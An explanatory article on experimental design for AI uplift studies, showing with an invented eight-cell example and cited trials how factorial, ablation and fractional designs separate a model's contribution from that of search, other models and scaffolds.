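# Factorial and ablation designs for separating an AI model's contribution from that of its tools

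## What an uplift study measures and why its result belongs to a bundle

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI system than when they don't. The uplift is the gain over a stated comparison condition. AI developers and governments use these studies to judge whether a new model would help someone do serious harm, for example by guiding a person with no laboratory training through producing a virus. Researchers can run the same comparison on an AI agent, a program in which a model takes many steps by itself, by giving it a tool in some runs but not in others.

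People and agents usually combine an AI model with other aids, such as web search, code execution and a second model that checks the first. When a participant has all of these, the final score does not show which of them helped. Factorial and ablation designs are experiments that can separate their effects. A factorial design varies two or more aids together, in all combinations or a planned fraction of them. An ablation removes or replaces one aid and measures the change. Both extend a simpler experiment with two groups.

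### The two-arm study

An arm is a group of participants (or agent runs) that all get the same aids. In the usual design, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes it, a treatment arm works with AI tools and a control arm works without them but has basic internet access. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomized controlled trials with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one without.

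In a randomized study, chance decides which arm each participant joins. Each participant has two possible scores, one with the AI and one without, but the researcher sees only one of them and has to estimate the other from other people's scores. If participants chose their own arm, the keen and technically confident might favor the AI arm, and the effect of their keenness would count as uplift. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in the traits people bring to the study. Researchers can then attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to pre-existing differences, as the glossary of *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. The uplift estimate is the average score of the treatment arm minus that of the control arm.

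That number can be zero or negative, which makes "uplift" an awkward word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, prefers "treatment effect" as its main label, which implies no direction. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift" because it is the established term in AI policy, but concede that it is a misnomer.

The control arm needs as much description as the treatment arm, because an uplift of 20 points means little unless the researcher says what the control group could use. Paskov and colleagues heard of control groups with basic internet search, with other non-AI software, and even with access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had the AI coding assistant Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures a gain over some earlier technology. That baseline also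 changes over time. Search engines now have AI built into them, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a control group with internet access may get AI help through the search page.

### What the treatment arm receives

Randomization balances the participants across arms but not the resources researchers give them, so the measured difference includes the effect of anything that only one arm receives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study whose control participants receive no extra resources while the treated participants receive both an AI system and a structured workflow, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the AI. The paper recommends keeping conditions identical except for AI access, and warns against combining the AI with a better interface or additional training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice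 Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) addressed the training problem by giving all participants the same four-hour course in using language models before randomly assigning them to arms.

Following that advice exactly still leaves a difficulty, because "AI access" usually includes several things. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a set of trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. It defines a system as one or more models together with an interface, the configuration that connects them, and any further parts. Under these definitions, the database from which a product retrieves documents is outside the model, as are an agent's memory store and the software that lets it use tools.

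The model under test is the one AI model whose contribution the researchers want to measure. A tool is something that a person or a model can call on while working, such as web search or code execution. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model working together. Similarly, Sun and colleagues decline to define models by the tasks they perform, because a system's performance on a task may come from the model interacting with other parts.

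A component is anything the researchers can switch on or off, such as the model under test, a tool or another company's model. Suppose the treatment arm gets a bundle of three components and the control arm gets none. The trial yields one difference between two averages, which combines the effects of all three components. No statistical method can separate their contributions using those two averages, because no participant had one component without the other two. Recruiting a thousand more people would give a more precise estimate of the bundle's effect but would not show how much each component contributed.

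Usage records also do not separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. Participants in the treatment arm choose how much to use each one, so comparing heavy users with light users reintroduces the self-selection that randomization was meant to remove. Researchers have to test other combinations of the model and tools to separate their effects.

### Writing the combinations down

A cell is one combination of components, with its average result. v(*S*) is the average score when the components in the set *S* are on and all the others are off. The cell with every component off is the bare condition, v(∅), and the cell with every component on is the full kit. Any uplift is a difference between two values of v, so a researcher has to name both the treatment and the comparison to define it.

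Each component has two states, so adding a component doubles the number of cells, and k components give 2<sup>k</sup> cells. Three components give eight cells, and ten give 1,024. A two-arm study fills two cells however many components there are, so with three components it leaves six empty.

The notation covers only what the researchers switch. The participants, task, time limit and scoring must stay the same from cell to cell, and so must the components themselves. This is hard to ensure with commercial AI because providers update models and safety filters without announcing it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had begun to see many more refusals from what was nominally the same model. If an update happens between running one cell and the next, the difference in their results combines the effects of the component and the update.

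### An invented study with all eight cells

The following study and its numbers are fictitious. Novices do a harmless technical task, which graders score from 0 to 100. The components are the model under test (M), web search (S) and another AI model (O). An upright S always means search, while the italic *S* in v(*S*) stands for any set of components. Cell names run the letters together, so v(MS) is the average score of novices who had the model under test and search but not the other model.

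| Cell | M | S | O | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (bare condition) | off | off | off | 10 |
| S | off | on | off | 20 |
| M | on | off | off | 30 |
| O | off | off | on | 26 |
| MS | on | on | off | 50 |
| SO | off | on | on | 44 |
| MO | on | off | on | 32 |
| MSO (full kit) | on | on | on | 54 |

To keep the arithmetic clean, treat these as exact averages with no sampling error.

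A two-arm study comparing the full kit with the bare condition would find 54 − 10 = 44 points of uplift. A study that allowed search in both arms, as many real ones do, would find 54 − 20 = 34. Both results are correct, but the first is the combined effect of the bundle M, S and O, while the second is that of M and O.

The 44-point gain is consistent with almost any contribution from M. An evaluator who had run only the two extreme cells would have seen the same results, 10 and 54, if M had been useless and search and the other model had reached 54 without it. They would also have seen them if M alone had reached 54 and the other two had added nothing.

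The complete table rules out both explanations. It should therefore be easy to measure M's contribution by comparing the score in each cell without M to the score when M is added.

| Already on | Score without M | Score with M | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| S | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| O | 26 | 32 | 6 |
| S and O | 44 | 54 | 10 |

The four subtractions give four different estimates of M's contribution, and the largest is five times the smallest. M accounts for about two thirds of the bundle's 44 points using the estimate from the row with search, but about a seventh using the estimate from the row with the other model. The example has no noise and every cell is present, so neither noise nor a flaw in the design can explain the spread. All four rows use the same model M, the same task and novices from the same population, and differ only in the novices' other aids.

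So even an evaluator with complete data has to choose a row or a rule for combining the rows. The best known of these rules is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order of adding the components.

### Why the part that belongs to M matters

For some purposes, 44 is the right number to report, because a person with the full kit does score 54. But a developer deciding whether to release M controls only one column of the table. Search will stay available whatever the developer does, and so will O if a competitor sells it. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said people often want a study to answer the safety question of what happens "if we launch this model" and users then grow more skilled with AI over the next few years. That question is about the effect of changing M with the rest of the world in place, which the total for the bundle does not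 measure.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people caught misusing its models typically pair AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some use different AI models at different points in their work. The 2025 edition describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently to feed them to other models. These reports cover only cases that OpenAI detected, so they are poor evidence of how common such combinations are, but they show that a study in which everyone uses M alone would miss some real misuse.

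Trials have begun to reproduce this behaviour. Hong and colleagues let treated novices move freely among several companies' models, as did Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. This makes the treatment arm more realistic but the result harder to attribute to any one developer.

Legal responsibility is another reason to separate the effects of different components, since the law may hold different parties responsible for them. The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of models and providers of systems. Sun and colleagues also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had built around the model had drawn out the behaviour.

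Suppose the developer of M has promised extra safeguards for any model that adds at least 15 points to a novice's score, without specifying which other tools the novice has. M adds 20 points for novices with no other aid and 30 for those with search, so by either figure it needs the safeguards. But it adds only 6 points for novices who already have O and 10 for those who have both O and search, and by either of those figures it can be released without them.

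## What it means to switch a model or a tool off

Each of those four figures also depends on what the novices had while M was off. In the invented study they had nothing in its place, so M adds 50 − 20 = 30 points for novices with search. If the researchers had instead given O to everyone who did not get M, M would add v(MS) − v(SO) = 50 − 44 = 6 points. The developer who promised safeguards at 15 points would therefore need them only if "off" means that novices get nothing in M's place.

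### Four versions of "off"

The simplest way to switch a component off is to remove it. The drop in score then measures everything the component did, including its side effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing the software around a model, gives the example of deleting a file of written instructions from an agent's prompt. This removes the guidance but also shortens the prompt, and prompt length can affect a model's answers.

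Researchers can also swap a component for an older or freely available one to measure what the new model adds to what people could get anyway. For example, under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's own researchers had in 2024.

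A moving baseline, which compares each release with the one before, can hide gradual progress that a fixed baseline would show. If five releases in a row each add 6 points, no single gain looks alarming, but the fifth release is 30 points above the starting point. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but is hard to reproduce, because a researcher can block today's AI tools but cannot restore the web as it was in 2021.

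An inert stand-in works like a placebo. It has the length and format of the real component but none of the useful content, so in principle it separates the effect of the content from the effect of adding more text. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tested whether a search system finds passages more easily when each one has a label giving its place in the document. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the retrieval score was 0.125 with true labels, 0.117 with no labels and 0.109 with shuffled labels of the same format and length. The true labels scored 0.008 higher than no labels and 0.016 higher than shuffled labels, but half of the larger difference arose because the shuffled labels lowered the score. On Wikipedia articles, shuffled labels and no labels scored the same, so the choice of off state made no difference.

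Other stand-ins have affected results much more. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model a long prompt containing solutions to unrelated problems, and its accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than when it solved the problem from scratch. More than half of the wrong answers matched an answer shown in the prompt for another problem. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. Erasing an agent's saved notes partway through a task cut its success rate by 14.1 points on average, but replacing them with notes of equal length from another task cut it by only 11.5. Notes from a similar task may have contained general advice that still applied.

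A tool can be switched off by removing it or by replacing it with a stand-in, and it helps to test both. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) gave nine model configurations 56 data tasks, with or without an AI-written guide to that kind of task. The pass rate was 67.5 percent with the guide, 68.3 percent with nothing and 66.9 percent with an equally long guide to office supplies. The guide looks slightly harmful compared with nothing and slightly helpful compared with the office-supplies text, though neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Huang calls the office-supplies text a control, "not a harmless placebo".

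A convincing placebo is harder to make for people, because they can tell whether a chatbot is answering usefully. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that hiding the treatment from participants is often infeasible. Part of the measured effect may then come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

Lastly, researchers can remove a component and let people choose among what remains. This comes closest to what happens when a company withholds a model, because people who lose one aid turn to others. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices without language models made more internet searches than novices with them. The control arm's score therefore includes the benefit of that extra searching.

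The resulting estimate depends on how many people find a substitute. Suppose that in the invented study, half of the novices who lose M switch to O, the other half use only search, and novices with M don't use O. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the off state averages (44 + 20) / 2 = 32 and M adds 18. That estimate would shrink if O became cheaper or better known, even if M stayed the same.

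### Splitting the search switch

Web search is harder to switch on or off than it looks, because search pages now have AI built in. In a preregistered study, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows for some searches. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google and the Chrome browser, and who each installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

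The extension randomly assigned people to three arms. In the control arm, 396 people saw Google's pages as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational interface, whenever they searched.

Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview the extension had removed. With overviews, 72 percent of searches led to no such click, compared with 54 percent when they were removed. On searches that triggered no overview, the extension had nothing to remove and the two groups behaved alike. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page.

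These figures compare only the searches for which the switch could matter, so they measure the effect of an overview when it appears. Averaged over all searches, including those without an overview, the effect of having the feature is only about 0.1 clicks per search (0.42 × 0.23). For agents with memory or retrieval, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends that the main comparison use tasks for which the system had a real chance to find something relevant.

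The experiment also hid the treatment in the first two arms, which is rare in this field. More than 95 percent of people in those arms either noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one. AI Mode was harder to impose because many people in that arm uninstalled the extension or added another one that forced Google back to plain web results. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat its results as exploratory.

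"Search" is therefore at least two components, a list of links and an AI that summarizes them, and researchers can turn the second on or off without changing the first. Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction, and found no difference in satisfaction without the overviews. They did not grade any tasks, so the experiment cannot show how much a summary would help a novice in an uplift study. It does show that a control group using ordinary Google would often see AI-written text, unless its questions were very unlike everyday ones.

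Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and the websites of AI companies on the control arm's devices and network, so their "search" condition means a web without AI tools. A study that leaves the summaries in place compares its model with search plus some AI, which may be more realistic in 2026 but leaves less room for the model to improve on the control. The overlap between arms is greatest when the search company also makes the model being tested. Google's AI Mode runs on its Gemini models, so in a trial of Gemini, control participants who could open AI Mode would have access to a version of the treatment.

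### Components inside other components

A chatbot may also search the web by itself. If researchers give novices a chatbot but block their search engine, the cell they label "M" is closer to "MS" unless they also disable the chatbot's search tool. Code execution has the same problem. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the publicly available models in a planned study could run code and install Python tools in their own environments. Taking away a participant's programming software would therefore not have switched off code execution.

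Code execution also needs someone or something to write the code. A programmer can use it without a model, but it adds little for a novice who cannot program. The score in the "code execution only" cell therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit.

Switching off another company's model means blocking every route to it, including products that run the same model under a different name. Hong and colleagues' treatment arm had models from three companies, so measuring the contribution of one company's model would have required another arm with only the other two companies' models.

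Some cells cannot exist. A person can search without an AI, so v(S) = 20 is an ordinary result in the invented study, but in an autonomous agent the model decides what to search for and what to do with the results. An agent with three components (a model, search and code execution) has eight cells in principle, but nothing acts in the four without the model. Researchers could score those four as zero, but search would then add nothing by definition whenever the model was off. They could also substitute another model, in which case switching the model off would mean replacing it instead of removing it.

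A fixed script can sometimes take the place of a model that has been switched off. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade-style records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5, while a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, which left the models few decisions that could affect the result. The scoring also checked only the form of a submission, not whether its data were correct, so it would have hidden differences between models anyway. Without the script's score, a reader could easily have credited the models with almost all of the 97.5 points.

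### What else changes with the switch

A switch labeled "search" or "memory" can change several things at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the descriptions of an agent's tools use up tokens, the units of text that a model processes, before the agent begins its task. Retrieved documents lengthen the prompt further. In Huang's experiment, adding the guide raised the average input from 287 tokens to 1,293. An agent with a fixed token limit may therefore have less room to reason when its tools are on.

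Switching tools off can also change the format of the answer. An agent with tools might submit its result through a special function, while the agent without tools types it as ordinary text. If the grading program misreads some of the typed answers, the tools will appear to improve the agent's ability when they have only made its answers easier for the program to read. Researchers can avoid this by giving both agents the same way to submit.

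Time limits have a similar effect in human trials. Hong and colleagues gave both arms the same four-hour sessions, so novices who prompted a model had less time to watch videos or read protocols. The measured effect of the model is therefore the benefit of prompting minus the benefit of whatever it displaced. With a longer time limit, novices might have done both.

Equal budgets are a common remedy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for agents, recommends comparing a group of cooperating agents with a strong single agent that has the same total budget for computation and tool use. This separates the effect of using several agents from the effect of extra computing power. It would be the wrong comparison for a study of real misuse, though, if people who set up several agents also spend more on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*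 suggests testing extra retries or a larger context budget in separate arms, which lets a researcher report both effects but requires more runs.

Safety filters also affect what switching a model on adds, because a model that is on but refuses a request may contribute nothing to that step. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, so their trial measured what the models could offer without that protection. Users of the public versions might have received less help.

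### What experts reported about controls, updates and cheating

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025. Seven of the experts worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each in government, an AI company and another organization. Nine of the studies they discussed were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Six studies concerned biology, and seven tried to assess worst-case misuse. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

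The paper sorts the experts' difficulties into nine challenges and rates how far each one stems from language models. Choosing a control group received the middle rating, meaning the problem is known in other fields but their usual remedies fall short. The experts explained that people add a language model to their existing tools rather than replace any single one with it, so no earlier technology is the obvious comparison. They proposed that researchers name the technology or workflow that the AI displaces, and that the field agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings such as academic research. Standard sets would make studies easier to compare, although a set chosen for academics might be a poor fit for a study of criminals.

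Keeping the treatment the same throughout a study was the only challenge to receive the top rating. Providers update models without notice, and these updates can also change a model's hidden instructions or plug-ins. If a change reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm receive different treatments at the same time. If it reaches everyone together, the comparison between arms can still be valid, but it now measures access to a changing service over several weeks. Hong and colleagues deliberately let the treatment change, adding GPT-5 to the treatment arm on August 7, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, in a trial that ended on August 22. Their treatment was access to whichever models were the three companies' newest at the time.

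The experts wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and give researchers secure access to old snapshots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises researchers to pin model versions. Pinning is equally important when the off state is an older model, since that model can also change or disappear. But researchers who use a model through a commercial service need the provider's help to pin it.

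Interference, which also received the middle rating, takes two forms. In contamination, people in the control arm obtain the AI themselves. One expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients probably could not obtain the drug. In a spillover, the AI affects people in the control arm indirectly, as when a classmate passes on a trick learned from a chatbot. Both usually make the arms more alike, which shrinks the measured effect.

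The proposed remedies include locked-down laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and separate rooms or schedules for the two arms. Researchers can also let participants admit to cheating after the study without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that the unit of randomization should match the way influence spreads, so if classmates share tips, each class should be assigned to a single arm. Hong and colleagues had the two arms work in separate spaces, on laptops the researchers supplied with email and messaging blocked.

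Some remedies create new problems. Blocking messages prevents spillovers but makes the setting less like ordinary life, where a novice could ask a friend. Larger rewards for success make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but give the control arm a stronger reason to cheat. Removing known cheaters from the analysis can bias the result, because the treatment arm has no matching group to remove. If the cheaters were the most determined people in the control arm, removing them would make that arm look weaker than it should.

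The interviews show which problems experienced researchers find difficult, but not how much these problems distort a typical result. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, so the interviews offer little evidence about practice inside the industry.

### Offering a component and using it

Researchers usually control only whether people are offered a model or tool, not whether they use it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in the treatment arm used between almost none and 1.4 million tokens, and 40 percent never uploaded an image to a model. In the control arm, 4 of 76 people reported using AI occasionally. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it whenever some people ignore the offer or some controls use AI despite the ban.

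A simple formula connects the two effects. Let *a* be the share of the treatment arm that uses the model, *c* the share of the control arm that uses it anyway, and *g* the gain from use, assumed equal for everyone. Then

difference between arms = (*a* − *c*) × *g*.

If using M adds 30 points, as it does alongside search, and 60 percent of the treatment arm and 10 percent of the control arm use it, the arms average 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 and 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 23. Offering M therefore raises the average by 15 points, half the effect of using it.

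A researcher who knows both shares can reverse the calculation to get 15 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 30. This works only if the offer affects scores solely through use of the model and discourages nobody from using it. If people gain different amounts, the result is the average gain among those who use M only when offered it, which excludes people who would use it anyway and people who would never use it.

The calculation also treats use as yes or no. When token counts vary as much as they did in Hong and colleagues' trial, a researcher has to decide whether one question to a chatbot counts as use, and that decision changes *a*.

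Another common approach is to analyze only the people who followed the plan. Hong and colleagues reported results for everyone they randomized and for the 128 of 153 participants who used their assigned tools at least once and, with few exceptions, attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among all participants, the success rates on the cell-culture task were 68.8 percent with AI and 55.3 percent without. Among the 128, they were 79.7 and 62.5 percent. The gap is wider in the second analysis, but that analysis includes only people who stayed, and the reasons for staying may differ between the arms. It also doesn't estimate the effect of using AI, because someone in the treatment arm could qualify by using web search alone.

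### What to record about each state

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* asks evaluators to report the exact model, its reasoning budget, the surrounding software, network access and the results of repeated trials. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a template under the headings identity, policy, budget and trace. When applied to public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems, the template revealed gaps in the information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. A study that switches components needs such details for every cell, including the ones where a component is off:

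- What took the component's place, whether nothing, a named older model, a stand-in text or the participant's own choice.
- Which AI features stayed within reach, including summaries on search pages and a chatbot's own search and code tools.
- The version of every model, the safety filters in force, the number of refusals, and the date of any change during the study.
- The time, tokens, retries and answer format in each state.
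- How many people or runs used the component when it was on, how many got hold of it when it was off, and what they used instead.
- Which cells could not exist, and what score, if any, the analysis gave them.

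## Choosing the arms: bundles, ablations, full and fractional factorials

Once researchers have settled what "off" means for each component, they have to choose which combinations to test. Few studies can test them all, and each omitted combination rules out some conclusions. The invented study has results for all eight, so we can check what a researcher would have concluded from any subset against the full results.

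### Bundles, additions and removals

The simplest design has two arms. Comparing the full kit with the bare condition measures only the bundle's combined effect of 44 points, but two arms can isolate M if M is the only difference between them. If everyone has search and half of the novices also get M, the trial measures the 30 points that M adds to search, but not what M adds for novices who already have O.

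Researchers can test every component by adding each one alone to the bare condition. This takes four arms (none, M, S and O) and shows gains of 20 points for M, 16 for O and 10 for S. The components interact, however, and M adds anywhere from 6 to 30 points depending on which others are on. These interactions happen to nearly cancel when all three are on, so the separate gains sum to 46 points, close to the full bundle's 44. A researcher who ran only these four arms and the bundle might wrongly conclude that the components work independently.

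The reverse layout starts from the full kit and removes one component at a time, which is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by an ablation study. The four arms are MSO, SO, MO and MS. Removing S lowers the score by 54 − 32 = 22 points, removing M by 54 − 44 = 10, and removing O by 54 − 50 = 4. Search now has the largest effect, although it had the smallest when added alone, and M's effect is half what it was when added alone. The three losses sum to 36, which leaves 8 of the bundle's 44 points unassigned.

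A third option is to add components cumulatively, which happens by default when a product team introduces features one at a time. Going from none to S to MS to MSO assigns 10 points to S, 30 to M and 4 to O. The total is always 44, but the split depends on the order. Adding O first, then M and finally S would assign M 6 points instead of 30.

The data in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) let us compare adding a component with removing it. The experiment tested all 32 on/off combinations of five parts of an agent's scaffold: planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. In the main test, the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and received a score between 0 and 1. Memory seems to help the bare model, since adding it raised the score from 0.047 to 0.075,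 but to hurt the complete agent, since removing it raised the score from 0.210 to 0.254.

That conclusion did not hold when Liu reran 16 of the 32 combinations with ten different random seeds. On average, the complete agent scored 0.177 with memory and 0.170 without it. The agent with tools alone fell from 0.284 in the single run to an average of 0.233 over the ten, a change larger than either memory effect. Testing every combination avoids the risk of an unlucky selection, but chance can still affect the result for each combination.

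Liu also argues that developers who add parts one at a time can get stuck, but Liu's own results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contradict the example. Liu says developers would stop at tools alone, with 22 percent correct, because adding any one part makes the agent worse. Yet tools with self-reflection scored 33 percent, and adding structured reasoning to those two gave the best combination, at 43 percent.

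With three components, the additions and removals together use all eight cells, so running both is the same as running the full factorial. With ten components, they use 22 of the full factorial's 1,024 cells.

### The full factorial

Agricultural researchers developed the factorial design about a century ago at the Rothamsted research station in England. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), the statistician Ronald Fisher rejected the common advice to ask Nature one question at a time. He wrote that Nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", in a passage that Yates (1935) quotes in *Complex Experiments*.

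Yates imagines two teams working on a new crop. One tests fertilizers on the variety it thinks best, and the other tests varieties at the usual level of fertilizer. If the second team finds a better variety, the first team's results apply to a variety that nobody will grow. The first team can reply that the variety trials used a level of fertilizer that nobody will now recommend. Testing every variety with every fertilizer would have prevented the dispute. Similarly, if an evaluator measures M without O and most users will soon have O, the results will apply to a setup that most users no longer have.

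A component's main effect is its average effect over all combinations of the other components, weighted equally. In the invented study, M adds 20, 30, 6 and 10 points in the four combinations of the other components, so its main effect is 66 / 4 = 16.5 points. Subtracting the average of the four cells without M from the average of the four cells with it gives the same number.

| Component | Cells with it | Average | Cells without it | Average | Main effect |
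|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 30, 50, 32, 54 | 41.5 | 10, 20, 26, 44 | 25 | 16.5 |
| S | 20, 50, 44, 54 | 42 | 10, 30, 26, 32 | 24.5 | 17.5 |
| O | 26, 44, 32, 54 | 39 | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 27.5 | 11.5 |

All eight cells appear in every row, so every participant contributes to the estimate of every main effect. Suppose the study has 160 novices, 20 in each cell. M's main effect compares the 80 who had M with the 80 who did not. Regrouping the same 160 people gives a comparison of 80 with 80 for search (S) and another for O. Yates described field plots as being "used twice over", and here each novice is used three times. If the researcher instead divided the 160 among four arms (none, M, S and O), each effect would compare 40 people with 40. Matching the factorial's precision would take 320 people with those four arms, or 480 with three separate two-arm experiments.

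Health researchers use factorials for this reason. The protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a planned test of five components of a program for people with HIV. Theplan is to enroll 512 participants, and by the protocol's calculation, five separate experiments would need 2,560. A related protocol, for a trial to increase COVID-19 testing, has 16 conditions but includes a caution against reading the design as a 16-arm trial. The analysis compares everyone who received a component with everyone who did not, rather than comparing the 16 small groups with one another.

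The saving applies only to main effects. To estimate M's effect for novices who have both search and O, a researcher must compare one cell of 20 with another, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is twice that of the main effect. If a release decision concerns only those novices, putting all 160 into the cells SO and MSO would be better. That two-arm trial would measure the 10 points as precisely as the factorial measures a main effect, but would give no information about anyone else.

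A main effect may also describe nobody. No novice in the invented study gained 16.5 points from M, and the average gives novices with no aids at all the same weight as those with search, even if nearly every real user has search. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023) address this in an extension for factorial trials of CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomized trials. With two treatments A and B, a researcher can compare everyone given A with everyone not given it, A alone with neither, or both treatments with B alone. Suppose all novices have search and the researcher switches only M and O. The three comparisons then give

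- (50 + 54) / 2 − (20 + 44) / 2 = 20 points for M on average,
- 50 − 20 = 30 points for M without O,
- 54 − 44 = 10 points for M with O.

Kahan and colleagues ask researchers to state which effect they want to estimate, because many trials compare everyone with A to everyone without it for efficiency, even though the researchers want the effect of A alone. The two effects are equal only if A and B do not interact. An interaction is the amount by which one component's effect changes when another is present, and here it is 10 − 30 = −20 points. The extension calls for an estimate of each interaction and its precision. It also advises against choosing the comparison after looking at the interaction, because that can bias the result.

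Measuring an interaction usually takes more people than measuring a main effect. In a balanced two-by-two experiment with *N* people, where scores within each cell have standard deviation σ, a main effect compares two groups of *N*/2 and has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. An interaction measured as a difference of differences combines four averages of *N*/4 people each, and its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio of signal to noise is a quarter as large, so measuring it equally well takes 4² = 16 times the sample. Gelman (2023) explains this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and adds that a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has a 10 percent chance of detecting such an interaction, and that statistically significant estimates of it are on average more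 than three times too large. The multiple depends on the assumed size of the interaction. M's interaction with O in the example above is as large as M's main effect of 20, so 4 times the sample is enough, and an interaction twice the size of the main effect needs no extra people. In sample-size calculations from *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, each halving of the interaction quadruples the total, from 664 people to 2,656 to 10,624. The median uplift study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 people.

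Researchers therefore have to choose what a factorial is for. According to later guidance by Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), a factorial trial generally cannot both test several treatments efficiently and measure their interactions. The guidance's example of efficient testing is the SEAFOOD trial, which tested aspirin and an omega-3 fatty acid for preventing bowel polyps on the assumption that neither would alter the other's effect. That assumption is safer when the treatments work along different pathways. It is hard to defend for M and O, because two chatbots answer the same questions.

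### Fractional factorials and aliasing

A fractional factorial runs a planned part of the full grid. Suppose a researcher fills only the four cells M, S, O and MSO. Each component is on in two cells and off in two, so M's effect seems easy to calculate:

(30 + 54) / 2 − (20 + 26) / 2 = 42 − 23 = 19.

But M's main effect is 16.5, and the example has no sampling error. The extra 2.5 points come from the interaction between search (S) and the other model (O). S and O are both on or both off in the two cells with M, and exactly one of them is on in the two cells without M. Comparing M on with M off therefore measures M's main effect plus the interaction between S and O.

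In the full table, averaged over M on and M off, search adds 15 points without O and 20 with O, a difference of 5. Yates defined the interaction as half of this difference, which is 2.5. Halving gives interactions the same standard error as main effects and lets a researcher add the two together, so the fraction estimates 16.5 + 2.5 = 19. It does not affect the 16-times rule, because it halves both the effect and its standard error.

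Two effects are aliases when a design can estimate only their sum. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the general formula for this layout, A + BC = ½(*a* − *b* − *c* + *abc*), where the small letters are the four cells' results. Putting in 30, 20, 26 and 54 gives 19 again. S is aliased with the M-by-O interaction, and O with the M-by-S interaction. The four unused cells form the other half of the grid, where each interaction is subtracted from the main effect instead of added to it.

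| Component | Main effect from all eight cells | Estimate from M, S, O, MSO | Estimate from none, MS, MO, SO |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 16.5 | 19 | 14 |
| S | 17.5 | 9 | 26 |
| O | 11.5 | 15 | 8 |

Search ranks last in the first half and first by a wide margin in the second. If the developer's promise of extra safeguards at 15 points referred to M's main effect, only one half's estimate would trigger them. Neither half includes both the bare condition and the full kit, so neither can be used to calculate the bundle's 44-point effect.

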